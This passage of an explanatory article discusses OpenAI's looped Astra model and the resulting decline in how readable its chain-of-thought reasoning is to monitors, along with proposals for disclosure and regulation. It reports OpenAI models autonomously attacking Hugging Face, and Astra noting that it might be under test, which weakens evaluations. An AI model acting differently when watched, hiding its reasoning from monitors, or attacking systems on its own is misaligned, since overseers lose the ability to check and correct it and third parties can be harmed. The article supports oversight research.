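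The two abilities may also be connected, since OpenAI found that they increased together. A model that needs its text to compute an answer has limited freedom in what it writes. If it can compute the answer in its activations, it can use the text to follow an instruction about style. Architecture could then indirectly affect how well a model controls what it writes, though nobody has shown that this happened in Astra.

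Better pretraining alone could explain much of the change, given how much OpenAI's perplexity scores have improved. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that greater depth could be a significant part of it. OpenAI could find out by testing Astra's silent reasoning at different numbers of loops, if the model allows this, or by comparing Astra with an ordinary model that had the same pretraining.

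OpenAI told reporters that it did not intend for Astra to write out less of its reasoning, according to Mills. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. An unintended decline may be harder to reverse than a deliberate one, because there is no single decision to undo.

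### What a less readable Astra costs

Greenblatt became more concerned about Astra itself after the test results came out. In a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". The concern applies regardless of how OpenAI achieved this. A mathematics problem that takes a person half an hour can involve several steps that build on each other, and someone who reads Astra's text may see none of them.

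Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed Kahn to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened, and OpenAI responded by promising to invest heavily in monitoring this text. Wildeford called a move away from readable reasoning "the wrong direction" and the use of recurrent depth potentially reckless, though he spoke before OpenAI had published its tests.

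Others thought the word "looped" had caused needless alarm. Raschka describes looping as simply reusing layers. A small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra parameters. The essay on Astra's architecture argues that there is no reason a 32-layer model that loops twice should be harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Its author guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because it uses the same weights on each pass and so can do fewer different things.

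That answers the objection to looping itself, but leaves open how much depth is safe. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, had been asking experts in circuit complexity about this. So far they agreed that a limit on depth helps much only if it is very low. Irving argued that a limit in the hundreds is a "fake bound". The five-cups example partly supports this view, since a few dozen layers could be enough to track thousands of swaps.

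OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI regards a model's own good behaviour as the main protection against harm, and monitoring as an additional one.

But OpenAI also uses chains of thought to find out whether the good behaviour is real. Pachocki writes that developers have to check because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and that reading the chain of thought has been OpenAI's primary bet for doing so. Apollo's results show why observing behaviour alone may not be enough. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo, which knew this only because Astra had written it down, therefore didn't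 consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way.

### What other companies might do next

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the example it set. If a leading company succeeds with recurrent depth, others may adopt it and add more loops until the reasoning is completely hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Greenblatt asked whether the new design makes it natural to scale up depth in the next training run.

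In an ordinary model, extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive, and nobody can add them afterwards. With a looped model, a company could do most of the training with few loops and increase the number at the end. If hundreds of loops turned out to be useful, the company could reach depths that it would never build from separate layers.

It isn't clear that more loops would be useful. The essay on Astra's architecture includes an AI-written summary of the research, in which larger models use fewer loops. Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 loops, Ouro used 4, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses 2. Small models without special stabilisation got worse at 3 to 6 loops. None of this research tested models as large as Astra, and the essay's author hadn't read most of it.

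Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings that large are hard to reconcile with the fact that every loop is another full pass through the same layers. One reader of the essay estimated that Loopie was about 30% faster than a model of the same effective size with separate layers, mostly because it used memory better. If the smaller figure is typical, companies would have a much weaker reason to copy OpenAI. They might still want to hide some reasoning from competitors, because a rival can't train its own model on steps that never appear in text.

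Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, wrote before Pachocki's reply that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", if the report was true. But the rule was never very firm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, advises developers in an issue brief to prefer architectures that need written steps for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give similar insight into models. A company can therefore argue that a large enough performance gain means all else isn't equal. Nanbeige's developers had also released a looped model about two months earlier with no comparable protest, though a 3-billion-parameter model sets a much weaker precedent than OpenAI's flagship.

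### Disclosure and its limits

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close Astra is to it.

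On 10 September, Redwood Research (2026) called on AI companies to report regularly on how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in activations, and to have outsiders verify the reports. Its researchers later worked out a depth measure for this purpose. A company could protect its trade secrets by reporting its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, such as Gemma 3's, with both calculated the same way. That would fix the main weakness of Pachocki's comparison. Sheffield and colleagues also think it would be useful to know the greatest depth at which a model could readily run and perform well, which would answer Greenblatt's question about the dial.

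Pachocki lists better pretraining and reinforcement learning among the causes of weaker monitoring. If they are the main causes, a company could report the same depth every year while its models wrote down less and less of their reasoning. Depth can also mislead in the other direction, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A single depth figure also doesn't distinguish one model that reasons in activations from a thousand that exchange activations with each other. Redwood's proposal therefore covers communication between models, and its researchers suggest a separate measure of how much computation happens without passing through text.

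*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes reporting on the text itself. Developers would publish four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much more the monitor detects with the chain of thought than without it. They would also let third parties read the text. In the paper's review of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company covered all four indicators. These measures could show a decline like Astra's whatever the cause. But a company can calculate them only once it has paid to train a model, and by then it wants to release that model. The results also depend on which tasks the company chooses.

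EU rules may already cover some of this reporting. Constantin writes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees such models. A regulator could use the filing to ask the questions that OpenAI hasn't answered in public. Unless the contents were published, the filing would be less useful to researchers debating the issue, and competitors who fear falling behind would still not know what the others were building.

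A different approach is to regulate results and leave the architecture to the company. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model, even internally, only if they can show through auditing and monitoring tests that they can still check it. Supporters of latent reasoning often say that better tools for reading activations will make up for the lost text, and under this rule they would have to demonstrate it. The rule would also cover a model like Astra without anyone having to establish whether it loops.

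Everything then depends on the tests, which can be limited, as Astra's were. The UK AI Security Institute ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability on tasks where the model acts over many steps, and Apollo had three days for its tests. A rule about depth is cruder than testing, but a company can apply it before it trains the model.
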